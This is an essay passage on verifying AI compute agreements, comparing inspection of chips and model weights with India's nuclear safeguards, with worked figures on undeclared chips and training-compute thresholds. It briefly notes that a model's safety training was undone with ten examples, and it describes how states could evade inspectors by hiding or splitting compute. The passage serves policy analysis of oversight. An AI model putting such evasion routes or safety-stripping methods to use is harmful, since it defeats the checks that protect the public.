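Plutonium made in a listed Indian reactor stays under safeguards wherever it goes. A similar rule for AI would cover any model trained in a declared data centre, or on chips that a supplier sold on condition of inspection.

Without such a rule, inspection would be easy to defeat. A government could train a model in front of the inspectors, copy its weights (the numbers a model learns in training) to an undeclared site, and use them there however it liked. Belfield proposes this kind of supervision for models the allied project gives to licensed companies or public bodies. Inspectors would check that the licensees did not copy the model or give it dangerous abilities through further training, much as the IAEA monitors low-enriched uranium delivered to a power station.

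Nuclear material is easier to track than an AI model, because removing 8 kilograms of plutonium from a store leaves it 8 kilograms short, while copying a model leaves the original in place. Network traffic records might reveal a copy being sent out of the data centre, because the operator would have to account for the transfer, but they would not reveal an employee carrying a copy out on a hard drive.

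It is also hard to say which later models the duty should cover. Under the mixed-fuel test in India's agreement, if only a small share of the fuel is safeguarded, only the same share of the new plutonium comes under safeguards. If an AI agreement applied the same test to computing, a government could train a new model on undeclared chips, using a supervised model's answers as training data. It could keep the supervised share of the computing close to zero and still copy much of what the supervised model could do.

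Small changes to a model are a problem too. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites researchers who undid a model's safety training with ten examples, for less than $0.20. The mixed-fuel test would cover the altered model, since nearly all the computing behind it was supervised, but no inspector would have seen the change.

A narrower duty would be more realistic. The government could promise to keep the weights of any model above an agreed size in declared data centres, and to notify the inspectors before moving the weights, as India must before it sends listed fuel to an unlisted plant. It could escape this duty by publishing the weights, since nobody can supervise every download. But this would also give its rivals the model.

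### An example with 200,000 chips

Suppose a state has 200,000 chips, each able to perform 10^15 arithmetic operations a second, which is about the speed of an H100. It declares 150,000 and keeps the other 50,000 outside inspection. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume they reach 40 per cent of their top speed. Over 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds, the undeclared chips perform:

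50,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 1.6 × 10^26 operations

Laws and draft agreements use the number of operations in a training run as a rough guide to how capable, and therefore how risky, the model will be. Gomes sets out the thresholds in the European Union's AI Act, the main current law of this kind. According to Belfield, 10^26 operations had become a standard threshold for extra scrutiny by 2024, partly through an American executive order that is no longer in force.

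| Operations in one training run | What the threshold triggers | Time the 50,000 chips need |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | Approval and monitoring, under the draft superintelligence agreement | 8 minutes |
| 10^23 | The EU's indicative sign of a general-purpose model; the draft's ban on further training of existing models | 83 minutes |
| 10^24 | The draft's ban on new training | 14 hours |
| 10^25 | The EU's presumption of systemic risk, which brings extra duties | 6 days |
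| 10^26 | Extra scrutiny, under the standard Belfield describes | 58 days |

The undeclared quarter of this state's chips could pass every one of these thresholds within two months, but a rule based on cluster size might miss them. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) note in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* that regulatory proposals often cite 10^20 operations a second as the capacity that should attract scrutiny, which is twice what the undeclared chips have.

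AI has no agreed equivalent of the IAEA's planning figure for the nuclear material needed to make one bomb, since the highest threshold in the table is 10,000 times the lowest. The right threshold also keeps falling. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing operations needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year.

The share that a state declares is a very poor guide to what it could do with the rest. The table compares the example state with a smaller and a larger one, using the same assumptions.

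| Total chips | Share declared | Undeclared chips | Operations they perform in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 75% | 1,000 | 3.1 × 10^24 |
| 200,000 | 75% | 50,000 | 1.6 × 10^26 |
| 2,000,000 | 95% | 100,000 | 3.1 × 10^26 |

The state that declares 95 per cent of its chips has the most undeclared computing power. Scher and colleagues argue more generally that the risk depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their proportion.

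A state can also raise its declared share without declaring any more of its existing chips. If the state in the example bought 300,000 more chips and declared them all, the share would rise from 75 to 90 per cent, but 50,000 chips would remain undeclared. India's inspected share of reactor capacity has risen in this way since 2006. The new chips could also free the undeclared ones for other uses by taking over their ordinary work, as imported uranium freed Indian uranium.

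Errors in the accounts of declared sites matter much less than undeclared chips. The 150,000 declared chips provide 324 million chip-hours in 90 days. If inspectors could not explain 1 per cent of those hours, the gap would amount to about 4.7 × 10^24 operations. That is more than the draft agreement would permit in one training run, but the undeclared chips would perform 33 times as many operations. An agency that spent its whole budget on perfecting the accounts at declared sites would be working on the smaller problem.

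*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals and finds that they deal mostly with controlling known sites and less with finding hidden ones. Koopmanschap and Barten expect finding hidden sites to be the first task to become impossible as the computing needed for a violation shrinks. Satellites reliably pick out data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. At that rate, 50,000 chips in one place would use about 50 megawatts and be easy to find, but the same chips split evenly across ten sites might escape notice.

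Under self-selected inspection, a state does not need to hide its undeclared chips, because having them breaks no rule. Foreign governments know where India's Dhruva reactor is, but they have no right to inspect it.

### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Turning a power reactor's fuel into bomb material takes time and usually leaves physical evidence, but a data centre can switch from weather forecasting to training a forbidden model in minutes, using the same chips. Power readings don't reliably show which work is running, because a government could disguise one kind as another, as Scher and Thiergart warn. The part-time inspection that India accepts at its Tarapur reprocessing plant would therefore be almost useless at a data centre.

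Inspectors could reduce the problem by limiting what the hardware can do. Training a large model requires groups of chips to exchange far more data than answering users' questions does. Scher and Thiergart suggest giving each group fast internal connections and slow external ones, so that it can run a finished model but can't usefully join a large training run. This would not stop a government from using a model it already has for harmful purposes, such as cyberattacks. Scher and colleagues consider such use much harder to check than training.

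The line between civilian and military work is also harder to draw for data centres than for reactors. India could argue about whether a breeder reactor was civilian, but the reactor stayed the same from day to day. One data centre may serve a bank, a university and the defence ministry on the same afternoon. If a government may exclude any site that does "strategic" work, it can keep inspectors out of any data centre by running a little military work there.

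Ownership also complicates the choice, because the Indian state owned the reactors it listed, while companies, some of them foreign, own most large data centres. The owner would have to admit inspectors to a building that holds its own secrets and its customers' data. Belfield recalls that the American drug industry lobbied against inspections under the treaty banning biological weapons because it feared losing trade secrets. He suggests that AI inspectors visit only the largest clusters and examine racks chosen at random. Scher and colleagues would let large data centres stay privately owned if inspectors could monitor them.

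A list of buildings also misses computing that a state rents abroad. An Indian agency could use chips in the Gulf and have no site in India to declare. One remedy, in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), is to audit how much capacity cloud companies provide to each customer. The country where the chips are would then be responsible for part of the inspection, whatever the customer's own government had chosen to declare.

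India's promise to keep a reactor under inspection has lasting value because a reactor can run for forty years or more. A similar promise about chips would lose value as more powerful chips came into use. Suppose the state in the example keeps its promise on all 150,000 declared chips, but puts its next 50,000, each three times as powerful, in undeclared sites. The declared share of its computing power falls from 75 to 43 per cent. A lasting commitment would have to cover replacements as well, and measure computing power instead of counting chips.

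### Is partial inspection worth having?

Many governments will not open everything to inspectors, so rejecting partial inspection may mean having no inspection. Gomes, who advises a regional government in Brazil, argues that restrictions without a supervised alternative lead people to hide what they are doing. One example is a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. A country that can buy chips openly in return for inspection has less reason to use smugglers.

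Partial inspection would also give inspectors practice. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* treats checks on exported chips as a trial for later agreements. It lists visits, video tours and a method with no obvious nuclear parallel, in which the seller asks for a chip back at short notice. A buyer who has passed the chip on can't return it. Even Scher and colleagues, who reject voluntary declaration in the final treaty, include it in the early stages leading to that treaty.

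The claim that partial inspection leads to fuller inspection has weaker support. Belfield notes that the IAEA's first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and that its model for comprehensive inspection came in the early 1970s. But that change happened because the NPT required its members to accept comprehensive inspection. India never joined the treaty, and it has not opened to inspection any of the reactors it excluded in 2006.

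An AI agreement could require from the start that all new chips go to declared sites, so that the declared share grows over time. This is easier to enforce than a search for old chips, because a few companies dominate production. Koopmanschap and Barten note that one company makes the most advanced chip-printing machines and three make the fast memory that AI chips need. The government could keep its existing undeclared chips, which would wear out or become too expensive to run. Nuclear negotiators never had this option, because a reactor excluded from inspection stays useful for decades.

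This plan would weaken over time because training methods improve while the chips age. If the threefold yearly gain continued for three years, 50,000 old chips could train a model that would have taken 1.35 million of them at the start. The agreement would therefore need a deadline for the government to retire or declare its old chips.

Critics of partial inspection worry most about false assurance. An agency could truthfully report that all work at declared sites was peaceful, and readers could take this as a verdict on the whole country, as they can with the IAEA's yearly sentence on India. The agency should therefore accompany every finding with an estimate of how much was left undeclared. This is more feasible for AI chips than for plutonium, because companies keep sales records. By Koopmanschap and Barten's account, the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2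 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. That leaves a large gap of 4.5 million chips, some of which may be in the places inspectors most need to know about.

Limiting the number of chips a state can leave undeclared would do more than a better report. At the speeds in the example, one chip performs about 1.3 × 10^22 operations a year, so a state with no more than about 7,900 undeclared chips could not perform 10^26 operations in a year. It could keep those chips for its army and intelligence services, and the rest would be open to inspection. The limit would have to come down as training methods improved. Because 7,900 chips use less power than satellites can reliably detect, inspectors would have to depend on sales records and informants to enforce it.

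The other serious objection is that each exemption encourages other countries to seek one, as Pakistan did when it asked for the same terms as India. An allowance open to any country that met published conditions would answer this objection, and suppliers would not have to decide which countries were friends.

The conditions would also have to apply to the United States and China, or the agreement would repeat the NPT's division of countries into two classes. Neither is likely to accept a limit of 7,900 undeclared chips, because each has far more computing than that in military and intelligence work. If they took a larger allowance for themselves, India could complain of unequal inspection, which it can't yet do about AI. Trivedi's 1967 amendment suggests setting every country's allowance at whatever the two leading powers will accept for themselves. That would be fair, but if they insisted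 on keeping a million chips closed to inspection, every other country could do the same.
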